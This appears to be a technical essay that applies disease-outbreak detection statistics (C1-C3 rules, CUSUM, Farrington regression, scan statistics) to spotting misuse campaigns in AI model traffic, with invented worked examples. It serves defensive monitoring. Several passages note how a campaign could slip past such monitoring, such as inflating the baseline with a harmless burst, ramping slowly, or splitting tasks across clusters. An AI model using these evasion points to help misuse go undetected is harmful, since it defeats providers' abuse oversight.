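Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a counterpart to Clio that formally guarantees differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. It describes clusters using only words from a fixed list, which has about 200 entries in some versions. To build the list privately, the system drops words that appear in too few conversations, which might include the vocabulary of a new misuse campaign in its first days.

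*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) produces a table instead of a cluster map. Analysts state their questions in advance. The system then identifies the attributes it needs, finds categories for each in the data, and has a model suggest categories that may be missing from the data. It releases an artificial table with similar statistics to the real one. On WildChat, answers to factual questions based on this table were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method. The table is closer to what epidemiologists use, because analysts can count combinations of attributes, such as payment requests written in Portuguese. But a model drawing on general knowledge is less likely to suggest categories for kinds of misuse that nobody has seen before.

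None of these projects is built to raise an alert about misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that comes closer, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts OpenAI does not keep. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The announcement doesn't explain how the system identifies related interactions or how often its alerts are right.

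### What a cluster map lacks

A cluster map rebuilt each day lacks three things a surveillance system needs: categories that mean the same thing every day, a baseline for each category, and a rule for when to raise an alert.

The parcel-fee messages show why unstable categories matter. They are partly about deliveries and partly about payments, so they lie between two larger groups of requests, and a slight shift in the groups' centres can move them from one group to the other. In this invented example, the real traffic does not change from Monday to Tuesday, and the number of parcel-fee messages doubles on Wednesday.

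| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real requests** | | | |
| Delivery updates | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Parcel-fee messages | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Payment reminders | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| **Clusters on the map** | | | |
| "Write delivery notifications" | 360 | 300 | 360 |
| "Write payment reminders" | 240 | 300 | 300 |

Monday's run groups the parcel-fee messages with the deliveries, and Tuesday's run groups them with the payment reminders. The reminders appear to jump by 25% although nothing has changed. By Wednesday the parcel-fee campaign has doubled, but the run splits its messages evenly between the two clusters, so the delivery cluster returns to Monday's level and the reminder cluster stays at Tuesday's. Anyone who had dismissed Tuesday's jump as noise would have no reason to look again.

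Random starting points are one cause of such shifts, and unrelated traffic is another. All the conversations share the same *k* centres, so a surge in essay requests during exam season can draw some centres away and force smaller groups elsewhere to merge. Replacing the model that writes the summaries could also change the counts, and Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep upgrading that model.

A provider can reduce the problem by clustering a whole month of conversations in one run and counting each cluster by day. The categories are consistent within that month, but each new run redraws them and changes the earlier counts. Alternatively, the provider can keep the centres from an old run and assign each new conversation to the nearest one. With Monday's centres, the delivery cluster would hold 360, 360 and 420 conversations. That rise would be real, but a doubling of the parcel-fee messages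 would appear as an increase of only 17% in the cluster.

A provider can count parcel-fee messages most reliably by defining them and having a classifier apply the definition every day, but somebody has to notice the messages first. If the classifier made no errors, it would find 60, 60 and 120. Anthropic similarly recommends that researchers measure how common a behaviour is by counting with fixed categories, and use the clusters to understand what is in those categories. If the provider had kept last month's conversations, it could also run the new classifier on them to get a history for the newly defined category.

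Even a stable count has to be compared with a baseline. A jump from 60 to 120 conversations in a cluster may be alarming in March but normal in the week before Christmas, when couriers are busy. Clio can show how clusters change over time, but Tamkin and colleagues don't describe calculating how many conversations to expect in each one.

They also don't describe a threshold that triggers an investigation. In their account, an analyst explores the map, zooms in on a broad category such as writing, and spots a suspicious cluster title. That depends on the analyst looking in the right place among thousands of clusters. Colouring the map by growth rate narrows the search, but some clusters will always be growing fastest, even when nothing is wrong.

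## How does an aberration detection system decide that a count is too high?

An aberration detection system calculates a limit from earlier counts and raises an alert when a new count exceeds it. The limit is the baseline plus an allowance for ordinary variation. For a usage cluster that averages 21 conversations a day, a count of 30 is surprising only if the daily counts usually stay close to 21. Detection methods differ in which earlier counts they use and in whether they judge each day separately or add up evidence over several days.

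### The past week as a baseline

*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that most methods before 2001 needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters, health departments wanted tools they could use at once. The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) offered three rules, C1, C2 and C3, that work with little more than a week of counts. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) explains that EARS was designed for short events such as the Olympic Games, which have little or no past data. A new usage cluster also has little or no past data.

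C1 uses the mean $\bar{y}$ and the standard deviation $s$ (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of the previous seven days. It measures how many standard deviations today's count $y$ lies above that mean:

$$C_1 = \frac{y - \bar{y}}{s}$$

C1 raises an alert when the result is above 3. Suppose a usage cluster has daily conversation counts of 18, 22, 20, 25, 19, 21 and 22. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 2.31, so the limit is 21 + 3 × 2.31, or 27.9. If the eighth day has 30 conversations, the count is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so C1 raises an alert.

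A count above the limit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the limit is based on rough estimates from only seven days. If counts followed a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation were known exactly, chance alone would push them over the limit on 0.13% of days. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that estimating both from seven days raises this to 1.55%, more than ten times as high.

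The seven days in the example also understate the normal variation. If people start conversations independently of one another at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean. A mean of 21 then gives a standard deviation of 4.58, about twice that of the seven days. With that much variation, 30 or more conversations would occur about one day in 27 without any campaign. About 4% of weeks would vary this little or less by chance. Among thousands of clusters, some will always be coming out of such a week, and C1 may flag them when their counts return to normal variation.

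Small clusters produce more false alerts. Allévius and Höhle work out a case with two counts of 1 and five counts of 2, where the three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alert 9.5% of the time. A new campaign would start at about this size. If all seven counts are zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and the formula divides by it. Setting a minimum standard deviation of 0.2 avoids this, but then a single case is five standard deviations above the mean. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (2009), Tokars, Burkom and colleagues raised the minimum to 1.0, which removed many of these nuisance alerts.

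### A campaign that raises its own baseline

C1 has a more serious weakness, because today's count becomes part of tomorrow's baseline. Suppose that instead of jumping to 30 on the eighth day, the cluster grows as a campaign adds a few more conversations each day, as in this table. The C2 column assumes that the week before the example had the same seven counts.

| Day | Count | C1 limit | C2 limit |
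|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 9 | 25 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 27 | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 11 | 28 | 31.5 | 28.2 |
| 12 | 30 | 33.5 | **29.6** |
| 13 | 31 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| 14 | 33 | 36.5 | 33.5 |

By day 14 the cluster's count is more than 50% above its old average, but C1 has not raised an alert. The growing counts raise the mean, and because they are spread out, they also raise the standard deviation.

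C2 leaves a gap of two days between the baseline and the day it tests, so its baseline for day 12 ends on day 9. The gap allows one alert, on day 12. By day 13 the campaign has raised C2's baseline too.

If a count rises by the same number every day, neither C1 nor C2 raises an alert once the whole baseline week falls within the rise. For C1, today's count is four daily increases above the mean of the past week, and that week's standard deviation is 2.16 daily increases. C1 is therefore 4 ÷ 2.16, or 1.85, however steep the rise. With its two-day gap, C2 is 6 ÷ 2.16, or 2.78, which is still under the threshold of 3. Only random variation in the counts would trigger either rule.

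C3 adds up C2 results from three days, counting only the part of each that exceeds 1, and raises an alert if the sum is above 2. On the steady climb, the sum is about 5.3. In the table's example, C3 would raise an alert on day 10. C3 also produces more false alerts. In Hutwagner and colleagues' simulated data without outbreaks, it flagged about 5% of days, compared with 3% for C1 and C2.

Fricker and colleagues found the same contamination in their simulations. C1 missed a larger share of big outbreaks when they lasted longer, because an outbreak that C1 didn't catch early became part of the baseline. An outbreak in the baseline can also hide a later one. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows this with a *Salmonella* outbreak caused by contaminated sprouts in Germany in 2011. Just afterwards, C1's limit was so high that a smaller outbreak would have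 gone unnoticed.

People who run misuse campaigns could exploit this. In the example, a burst of 60 harmless requests on day 7 would raise the next day's C1 limit from 28 to 71, and the limit would stay high for a week. The burst would cause an alert, but staff who looked into it would find nothing wrong.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far counts exceed the baseline, so several slightly high days can trigger an alert together. It comes from factory quality control, where E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011) give the usual form in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*:

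$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{y_t - \mu}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected count and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The constant $k$, often 0.5, is a small amount subtracted each day to keep the total near zero when nothing unusual is happening. Taking the maximum prevents a run of quiet days from pushing the total below zero, which would hide a later rise. The system raises an alert when the total passes a threshold $h$. In Fricker and colleagues' simulations, thresholds between 2.9 and 4.2 gave one false alert per 100 days on average.

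Suppose the provider keeps the first week's mean of 21 and standard deviation of 2.31 and sets the threshold at 4. The total is 0.8 on day 8, 2.0 on day 9 and 4.1 on day 10, when it triggers an alert at a count of only 27. C2 did not trigger an alert until day 12. One of the two days gained comes from holding the baseline fixed, since a fixed limit of 27.9 would have triggered an alert on day 11. The other comes from adding up the evidence over several days.

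The CUSUM's advantage doesn't depend on the calm first week. With the Poisson standard deviation of 4.58, the CUSUM raises its alert on day 13, while on day 14 the count is still below a fixed limit of 34.7, three standard deviations above the mean.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts published in 1959, also gives the system a memory. It mixes today's count with yesterday's average:

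$$z_t = (1-\gamma)\,z_{t-1} + \gamma\, y_t$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.3, today's count has a weight of 0.3, yesterday's 0.21 and the day before's 0.147, so older counts gradually matter less. Averaging reduces noise, so the limit can be tighter than for single days. The standard deviation of the average settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\gamma/(2-\gamma)}$, which is 0.97 here, so a limit three standard deviations above 21 is 23.9. Starting from 21, the average reaches 24.1 on day 10, the same day as the CUSUM's alert. If $\gamma$ is 1, the method uses only the current day's count.

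A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, so Fricker and colleagues fitted a trend line to as many as 56 recent days, adjusting for the day of the week where needed, and ran the CUSUM on the differences between forecast and actual counts. A few campaign days have much less influence on eight weeks of data than on one week. They recommended replacing the EARS rules with this method. However, *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) tested six methods on New York emergency department data, and a CUSUM did worst.

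### Farrington's regression

With several years of data, a system can estimate what is normal for the season. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) introduced the best-known method of this kind, developed for weekly infection reports in England and Wales. European public health institutes adopted the method widely, partly because it can be used for many diseases without tuning it for each one.

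To judge one week, the original method collects the same week and its neighbours from earlier years. Five years with three weeks on either side make 35 baseline weeks. It then fits a trend through them, assuming

$$\log \mu_t = \alpha + \beta t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_t) = \phi\,\mu_t$$

The logarithm makes the trend a percentage change per week and keeps expected counts positive. The factor $\phi$ allows for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution permits, for which $\phi$ would be 1. Next, the method gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that last year's outbreak doesn't raise this year's limit, and fits the trend again. In its simplest form the limit is

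$$U = \hat\mu + z\,\sqrt{\phi\,\hat\mu + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the expected count, $z$ sets how rare a false alert should be, and the last term covers the error in estimating $\hat\mu$. For a cluster with an expected count of 21, a $z$ of 2.58 (a false alert about once in 200 tests) and a negligible estimation error, the limit is 33 if $\phi$ is 1 and 41 if $\phi$ is 3. Neither would flag the count of 30 that triggered C1.

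The original method produced too many false alerts. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that it used too few baseline weeks and down-weighted high counts too drastically. Treating ordinary high weeks as outbreaks makes the data look less variable than they are, which lowers the limit. Their version uses all the past weeks, adjusts for each part of the year, and down-weights only much more extreme counts. It also calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution instead of a bell curve, because the negative binomial better suits lopsided, highly variable counts. The standard software also leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline, for the same reason that C2 has a two-day gap.

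A provider could hardly copy these settings, because few usage categories have a stable history of several years, and leaving out the last half-year would discard most of the relevant data for a fast-growing service. The regression itself is easier to reuse. For instance, a provider could define a category, apply it to stored conversations, and fit the regression to a few months of the resulting daily counts.

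### What makes model traffic hard to predict

Neither Anthropic's paper on Clio nor OpenAI's description of its Signals data reports a test of these methods on the company's own traffic, so how many campaigns they would catch there is an open question. But we can tell from the formulas which features of the traffic would cause problems.

The weekly cycle is the simplest pattern. Suppose a cluster of office tasks has 100 conversations on each weekday and 40 on each weekend day. C1 puts them all in one baseline, with a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 29, so its limit is 171. On a Saturday, a campaign could quadruple traffic to 160 without causing an alert. BioSense, the CDC's national system, kept separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. Tokars and colleagues found that the split helped at military clinics, which were nearly empty at weekends, but slightly reduced detection at hospital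 emergency departments, which were equally busy all week. Separate weekend baselines have to use older data, so a provider should use them only for clusters that have a weekly cycle.

User growth is a particular problem for the CUSUM. Unkel and colleagues warn that it reacts to small lasting changes, such as more complete reporting by laboratories, as readily as to an epidemic. In a cluster with 2,100 conversations a day and Poisson variation, the standard deviation is 46 and the usual deduction is half that, or 23. Any lasting rise of more than 23 conversations a day, or 1.1%, will make the total climb until it triggers an alert. Unless the baseline includes a trend, ordinary growth would set off alerts in every large cluster.

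A new model or a price cut can change counts overnight, and the old baseline is then of little use for predicting them. One solution is to start a new, short baseline. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (2025) describes a Brazilian system that used C1 and C2, which need only a short baseline, because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the country's health records. Another solution is to include known events in the regression. Salmon and colleagues describe a model of German *Campylobacter* infections with terms for the Christmas and New Year weeks and for a period in 2011 when worry about another infection led doctors to test more patients.

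A provider could add such a term for the days after a launch, but the expected count would then include traffic from any campaign that surged at the same time, as MiniMax's did.

Heavy users and automated agents make counts more variable because their conversations don't arrive independently. If every user opens ten conversations at once, the count is ten times a Poisson number of users, and its variance is ten times its mean. This ratio of variance to mean is the factor $\phi$ in Farrington's method. In a cluster with a mean of 21, the standard deviation rises from 4.6 to 14.5, and a three-standard-deviation limit rises from 35 to 64. If a campaign then added 40 conversations from 40 accounts, the count would usually stay below the limit.

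Counting accounts instead of conversations would expose that campaign, since the cluster normally has only about two active accounts a day. But a campaign that sent thousands of requests from one account would add only one to the account total, so a provider needs to count both accounts and conversations.

### When to model shares instead of counts

Many of these disturbances affect the whole service at once, so dividing by total traffic removes much of them. Tokars and colleagues calculate the expected count from a syndrome's recent share of all visits:

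$$\text{expected count} = \text{today's total} \times \frac{\text{the syndrome's baseline visits}}{\text{all baseline visits}}$$

The example cluster had 147 conversations in its first week. If the service had 70,000 that week and a launch then brings 15,000 in one day, the formula predicts 31.5 for the cluster, so a count of 30 is not unusual. On a holiday with only 6,000 conversations, it predicts 12.6, so a count of 22 deserves attention even though it would be ordinary on a normal day. In the military data, combining this adjustment with separate weekend baselines, a longer baseline period and the higher minimum standard deviation doubled the share of artificial increases that C2 detected, from 41% to 82%, at the same overall alert rate.

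Shares work well when the total and the cluster rise and fall for the same reasons, but they mislead when something unrelated changes the total. In Germany, the share of *Salmonella* patients who are in hospital rises every December, even though the number in hospital stays the same. Salmon and colleagues suggest that people with mild infections skip the doctor because they don't need a sick note during the holidays.

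On a model service, one company's automated agents could double the total number of conversations in a day. The expected count for the example cluster would then rise from 21 to 42, and a campaign that doubled the cluster's traffic would look normal. A better denominator is similar traffic, such as all conversations in the same product, excluding the few largest accounts. The raw count is still worth monitoring alongside the share, because a campaign large enough to dominate the service would also inflate the denominator.

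### Thousands of clusters at once

False alerts add up across clusters, as they do across county health systems. With 5,000 clusters and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alert in each cluster each day, a provider can expect five a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the clusters vary independently, more than 99% of days will have at least one. C1 would produce far more, about 78 a day, at the 1.55% false-alert rate that Allévius and Höhle calculate. False alerts in model traffic would also arrive in groups, because a launch that disrupts one cluster's baseline disrupts hundreds.

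The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alert by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alert in a day to 5% across the 5,000 clusters requires a limit for each cluster that its count would exceed by chance once in 100,000 days. For a Poisson cluster with a mean of 21, the count needed for an alert rises from 37 to 44, so smaller campaigns go undetected.

False discovery control sets a different target, the expected share of alerts that are false. It starts from each cluster's p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing unusual is happening. The standard procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that grows with its rank. For 5,000 clusters and a target of 10%, the limit is the rank times 0.1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00002. These are the six smallest p-values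 on an invented day:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.000008 | 0.00004 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.00010 | No |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 0.00012 | No |

The procedure finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, here the fourth, and raises an alert for that cluster and every cluster ranked above it. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would flag only the first two, and a plain limit of one in 1,000 would flag all six. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* applies false discovery control to disease counts from neighbouring regions.

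The 10% figure is an average over many days, and it holds only if the p-values are right. If a provider assumed Poisson variation in clusters full of heavy users, the p-values would be far too small and most alerts could be false. On days without any campaign, every alert is false, but the procedure raises any alerts on at most 10% of those days.

England's system instead ranks its alerts. It ran every week on more than 3,300 organisms, and Noufaily and colleagues recommend keeping its exceedance score, which divides the excess over the expected count by the excess needed for an alert:

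$$X = \frac{y - \hat\mu}{U - \hat\mu}$$

A score of 1 or more is an alert, and staff can investigate the highest scores first. Suppose one cluster has an expected count of 21, a limit of 33 and an actual count of 45, which gives a score of 2. A second cluster has an expected count of 2,100, a limit of 2,220 and an actual count of 2,280, which gives a score of 1.5. The first cluster ranks higher, although it is only 24 conversations above its expected count and the second is 180 above. Ranking helps a team that can investigate only three alerts a day choose which ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alerts.

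Testing clusters one by one also misses a campaign spread thinly across many of them. Two extra conversations a day in each of 50 clusters with a mean of 21 would not stand out in any single cluster. Added together, the 50 clusters have an expected count of 1,050 and a Poisson standard deviation of 32, so the extra 100 conversations are 3.1 standard deviations above normal. Allévius and Höhle describe how German researchers combined counts this way for rabies in foxes, running Farrington's method on each of the 26 districts of Hesse, on three larger areas and on the whole state. Districts have fixed neighbours, so it was clear which ones to add up. A provider would have to find the right 50 clusters among 5,000. Searching through many combinations increases the chance of false alerts, and scan statistics correct for this.

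## How do scan statistics find a cluster of unknown place, size and duration?

A scan statistic tests many overlapping groups and periods, finds the excess least likely to be due to chance, and corrects for the number of combinations tested. It helps when staff don't know which clusters a campaign uses or when it began. Health departments have the same problem when an outbreak might cover one postcode for a day or twenty for a week.

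The mathematician Joseph Naus studied such searches in the 1960s. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, adapted the idea for New York's emergency departments. Their version needs only the place and date of each case, not the size of the population at risk, which a hospital rarely knows. An AI provider likewise doesn't know how many people might ask its model for a given kind of text.

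### Cylinders and expected counts

If a city map lies flat and time runs upwards, a circle on the map extended over several days forms a cylinder. The program draws a circle around one postcode, then widens it to take in the next nearest, and continues up to a maximum radius. For each circle it tries the latest day, then the latest two days, and so on. Every cylinder includes the latest day because the aim is to find ongoing outbreaks. A wide, short cylinder fits a sudden outbreak across a borough, and a narrow, tall one fits a slow outbreak in one neighbourhood. A search may cover millions of cylinders.

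The program works out the expected count for each area and day from the totals alone:

$$\mu_{zd} = \frac{(\text{all cases in area } z) \times (\text{all cases on day } d)}{C}$$

where $C$ is the total number of cases. It then adds up these values over the cylinder. Suppose a provider has 10,000 conversations from the past 30 days and treats each group of linked accounts as an area.

| | Last two days | Previous 28 days | Total |
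|---|---|---|---|
| One account group | 56 | 344 | 400 |
| All other accounts | 644 | 8,956 | 9,600 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The group has 4% of all the conversations, so we would expect it to have 4% of the last 700, or 28, but it has 56.

Like a baseline built on shares of traffic, this calculation adjusts for a product launch that raises everyone's traffic. It assumes that a group's share stays the same from day to day, but the shares of office workers and hobbyists would change every weekend. Kulldorff and colleagues address this by comparing each day of the week only with the same day in other weeks.

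The method finds only outbreaks that start locally, because a rise that affects every group equally changes no group's share. Jones and Kulldorff (2012) point out in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* that the method also adjusts away clusters that persist for the whole period. A group's share can also rise because counts in other groups have fallen. If a provider's service failed across Europe for a day, account groups in Asia would appear to surge.

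### Scoring a cylinder

The program scores each cylinder with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a raised rate inside the cylinder than an unchanged one. With $c$ cases observed and $\mu$ expected, its logarithm is

$$\text{LLR} = c \ln\frac{c}{\mu} + (C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-\mu}$$

whenever $c$ is larger than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. For the account group,

$$56 \ln\frac{56}{28} + 9{,}944 \ln\frac{9{,}944}{9{,}972} = 38.82 - 27.96 \approx 10.9$$

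When the cylinder holds only a small part of the data, the formula is close to $c \ln(c/\mu) - (c-\mu)$, which gives 10.8 here. The score depends on the number of conversations as well as the ratio of observed to expected. Two conversations where one was expected is also a doubling, but it scores only 0.4.

A log likelihood ratio of 10.9 means that the data are about 52,000 times as likely under the raised rate as without it. This alone doesn't establish that a cluster is real, because the program reports the best of a great many cylinders, and one will always score highest even if there is no cluster. In two published results, similar scores differ greatly in how often chance would match them. *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring* (Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2008) reports a score of 10.9 in Massachusetts data on respiratory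 illness, which chance alone would match about once in 91 days. In a weekly search for new coronavirus variants, chance would match a score of 11.5 once in 4,808 years.

### Shuffling the dates

The program shuffles the dates to find out how high the top score gets by chance. Every conversation stays in its account group but gets a random date from the pool of actual dates. The group still has 400 conversations and the last two days still have 700, but the shuffle removes any connection between group and date. The program then repeats the entire search on the shuffled data and records the highest score.

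New York's daily analyses use 999 shuffles. If the real top score ranks $R$ among all the top scores, real and shuffled, then

$$p = \frac{R}{999 + 1}$$

Suppose two of the shuffled searches produce a top score above 10.9. The real score then ranks third, so $p$ is 0.003. With one search a day, chance would produce a score this high about once in 333 days (the recurrence interval). If 49 shuffled searches had scored above 10.9, the interval would be 20 days.

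It's essential to compare maxima because the provider didn't choose this account group in advance. Considered alone, the group would reach 56 conversations by chance about twice in a million tries, so its own shuffled scores would almost never come near 10.9. The shuffled searches cover the same overlapping cylinders as the real one, so they also correct for the overlap. A Bonferroni correction would treat the cylinders as separate tests and set the threshold too high.

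One scan over 5,000 clusters, with a threshold of one year, should give one false alert a year, while testing each cluster separately at a one-in-1,000 threshold would give five a day. But to be detected, a real campaign has to stand out more than the strongest chance cluster anywhere in the data.

Kulldorff and colleagues tried a simpler method, using each postcode's count from a week earlier as its expected count, without shuffling. It failed on New York's data, producing at least one "statistically significant" signal on each of 365 days, because the calculation ignored the random variation in the earlier counts.

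One weakness of shuffling is that it treats cases as independent. If one customer's software opens 40 conversations in an hour, the shuffle scatters them over the month, so the shuffled scores are too low and the burst looks like an outbreak. Health data has the same problem when family members infect one another. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the free software for these scans, recommends keeping only one case per household when that happens. A provider could likewise keep one conversation per account per day for the scan, and keep a separate count of all conversations.

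### The New York test

Kulldorff and colleagues tested the method by replaying a year of emergency department visits for diarrhoea, from November 2001 to November 2002. Each day's analysis used only the data available by then. The data came from 38 of the city's 66 emergency departments, which together handled about 75% of visits. The scan searched circles of up to 5 kilometres and periods of up to seven days, against 30 days of data. It ran separately by home postcode and by hospital, because people may fall ill near work.

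The strongest signal by home postcode came on 9 February 2002. In 17 postcode areas of the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, 63 people had gone to hospital with diarrhoea over two days, compared with an expected 34.7. A signal this strong would occur by chance about once every 5.5 years. Visits rose sharply across the city from the next day until 20 March, mostly among small children, and laboratory tests suggested rotavirus was the cause.

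With a threshold of one year, the two analyses produced eight signals, compared with about two expected by chance. After including a later influenza signal from live use in 2003, the team judged that four of the five strongest signals were likely local precursors of citywide outbreaks. The fifth, ten cases at a Queens hospital when 2.3 were expected, matched no known outbreak.

Only two of the four signals called precursors came just before citywide rises, the rotavirus signal and a norovirus signal in November 2002. Another norovirus outbreak had begun shortly before its signal in November 2001, and the influenza signal came 12 days into a gradual citywide increase. The test therefore shows that the method finds real outbreaks with few false alarms, but it gives only two clear examples of early detection. The method also missed several outbreaks in institutions, including one among schoolchildren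 who went to a hospital outside the system.

The first attempt had produced several highly significant signals that came from missing hospital data. Suppose ten hospitals each see ten cases a day, but one sends nothing for 15 days and then reports normally for the final week of the month. Its share of the month's cases is too low, so its expected count for that week is only about 37. Its normal 70 cases then look like an outbreak, with a larger excess than the one in the Bronx and Manhattan. Kulldorff and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the affected hospitals or days before each analysis. A provider whose logging failed for one product would likewise need to remove that product or the affected days.

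### What could replace the map?

The scan can work without geography. Levin-Rector and colleagues describe a New York analysis that replaces location with the serotype of *Salmonella*, a subdivision of the species, to find citywide rises in a single serotype. The analysis assigns each serotype an arbitrary position, and the method is otherwise unchanged. An AI provider could try several substitutes for location, but the evidence for these scans comes from health data, so their use on model traffic is a proposal.

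| Substitute for place | What counts as nearby | Campaign it might find | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Nothing, or related languages | Propaganda for one country | Working in English |
| Region | Neighbouring regions | A local scam | Proxy services |
| Product | Nothing | Abuse of one interface | Use of several products |
| Account links | Shared cards, addresses or timing | A network of fraudulent accounts | A fresh card and address for each account |
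| Embedding position | Similar conversation summaries | A shared template or method | Dividing the task into unlike pieces |
| Hierarchy of uses | Clusters in the same category | A method that spans several clusters | Uses in unrelated categories |

Language is easy to record and is most useful for finding a cluster when the cluster's language is rare. Sixty extra conversations score about 32 in a language that normally has 40 over the period, but less than 1 in English if it normally has 40,000.

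When a scan covers account groups, any busy new customer gets a high score. Suppose a group had no conversations until two days ago and now has 56. Its expected count, calculated from the totals, is only 3.9, so it scores about 97, far above the 10.9 of the established group that doubled. This is useful in virus surveillance, where officials want to find variants with no past, but most new customers of a model are harmless. A provider would have to compare new groups with each other, or scan only established groups and check new ones some other way.

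Embedding positions are the closest substitute for a map. Clio already computes one for each conversation summary, so a scan could draw balls around these points instead of circles on a map. Because the balls overlap, the scan would avoid the problem of a campaign that straddles two clusters. In the invented example, parcel-fee messages doubled from 60 to 120 inside a delivery cluster of 360, and the cluster as a whole would have scored only 4.7. A ball that held only the parcel-fee messages would score about 23, wherever the cluster boundaries lay.

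Distances on a city map are accurate and fixed, but distances in an embedding depend on the model that computed them, so a provider would have to use one model for the whole period. Distances in spaces with hundreds of dimensions also tend to be much alike, so "nearby" means less than it does between postcodes. The search is also large. New York's analysis used 446 centres and took seconds. With 100,000 conversations as centres, balls of up to 1,000 neighbours and seven durations, one search covers 700 million windows, and repeating it for 999 shuffles brings the total to 700 billion. Using a few thousand fixed centres would be more practical but somewhat less precise.

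Jones and Kulldorff tested how much geographic precision matters. They planted artificial outbreaks in insurance records of viral lung infections in Tennessee, then replaced exact addresses with postcodes and with counties. The share of data sets with a significant cluster fell by only about 1.4% and 2.0% on average. Coarser data made the clusters' locations less accurate, because the scan included unaffected areas. Outbreaks with a radius of up to 16 kilometres were hard to find at any resolution, with detection never above 26%. If the same holds for model traffic, broad categories might be enough to raise an alert, but investigators would have more harmless conversations to sort through.

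### Scanning a hierarchy of uses

A new form of misuse may show up in one narrow cluster or across a whole category of clusters, and nobody knows which in advance. Microbiologists have the same problem with strains of bacteria. From 2009 to 2012, laboratories in Argentina scanned weekly data on *Shigella*, a cause of dysentery, at several levels: all *Shigella* together, each species, each serotype and each pattern of antibiotic resistance. *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina* (Viñas, Tuduri and colleagues, 2013) reports 32 signals. The laboratories examined the bacteria's DNA for 26 of them and found closely related strains in 22.

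The system missed one outbreak because resistance to cefpodoxime, an antibiotic, wasn't yet among its categories. The cases appeared only as a weaker rise in a broader group, with a recurrence interval of 116 days, short of the 365-day threshold. A provider's hierarchy might similarly dilute a new kind of misuse in an old category until someone adds a category for it.

Each level in Argentina was a separate analysis with its own false alerts, but the tree-based scan statistic searches all levels together. It starts from a tree of categories that run from broad to narrow, cuts the tree at every possible point, and tests the branch beyond each cut. In the search for drug side effects in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, one cut isolates a single bowel disorder and another takes in every disease of the digestive system. Kulldorff introduced the method in 2003 to study deaths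 from occupational disease. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, found 44 studies of it, 26 of which applied it to the side effects of drugs or vaccines.

The version closest to what a provider needs also searches over time and shuffles dates. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes how New York used it on the coronavirus's family tree. On 22 June 2023, the scan flagged a variant called EG.5.1 based on 11 samples when 2.5 were expected. Seven weeks later, the World Health Organization named its parent lineage, EG.5, a variant of interest. This example is a selected success, and EG.5.1 ranked fourth among the six variants the scan listed that day. The search covered about 200 branches and took just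 over four minutes.

New York also ran the scan on *Salmonella* for a year and found 17 clusters. Two were errors in which a laboratory had sequenced the same patient's bacteria more than once. The other 15 were worth investigating, though seven remained unsolved.

For model traffic, the natural tree is Clio's hierarchy of clusters and categories. Suppose again that a campaign adds four conversations a day to each of 50 clusters that normally have 21 each. A single cluster scores about 0.4, but a branch containing all 50 scores about 18.

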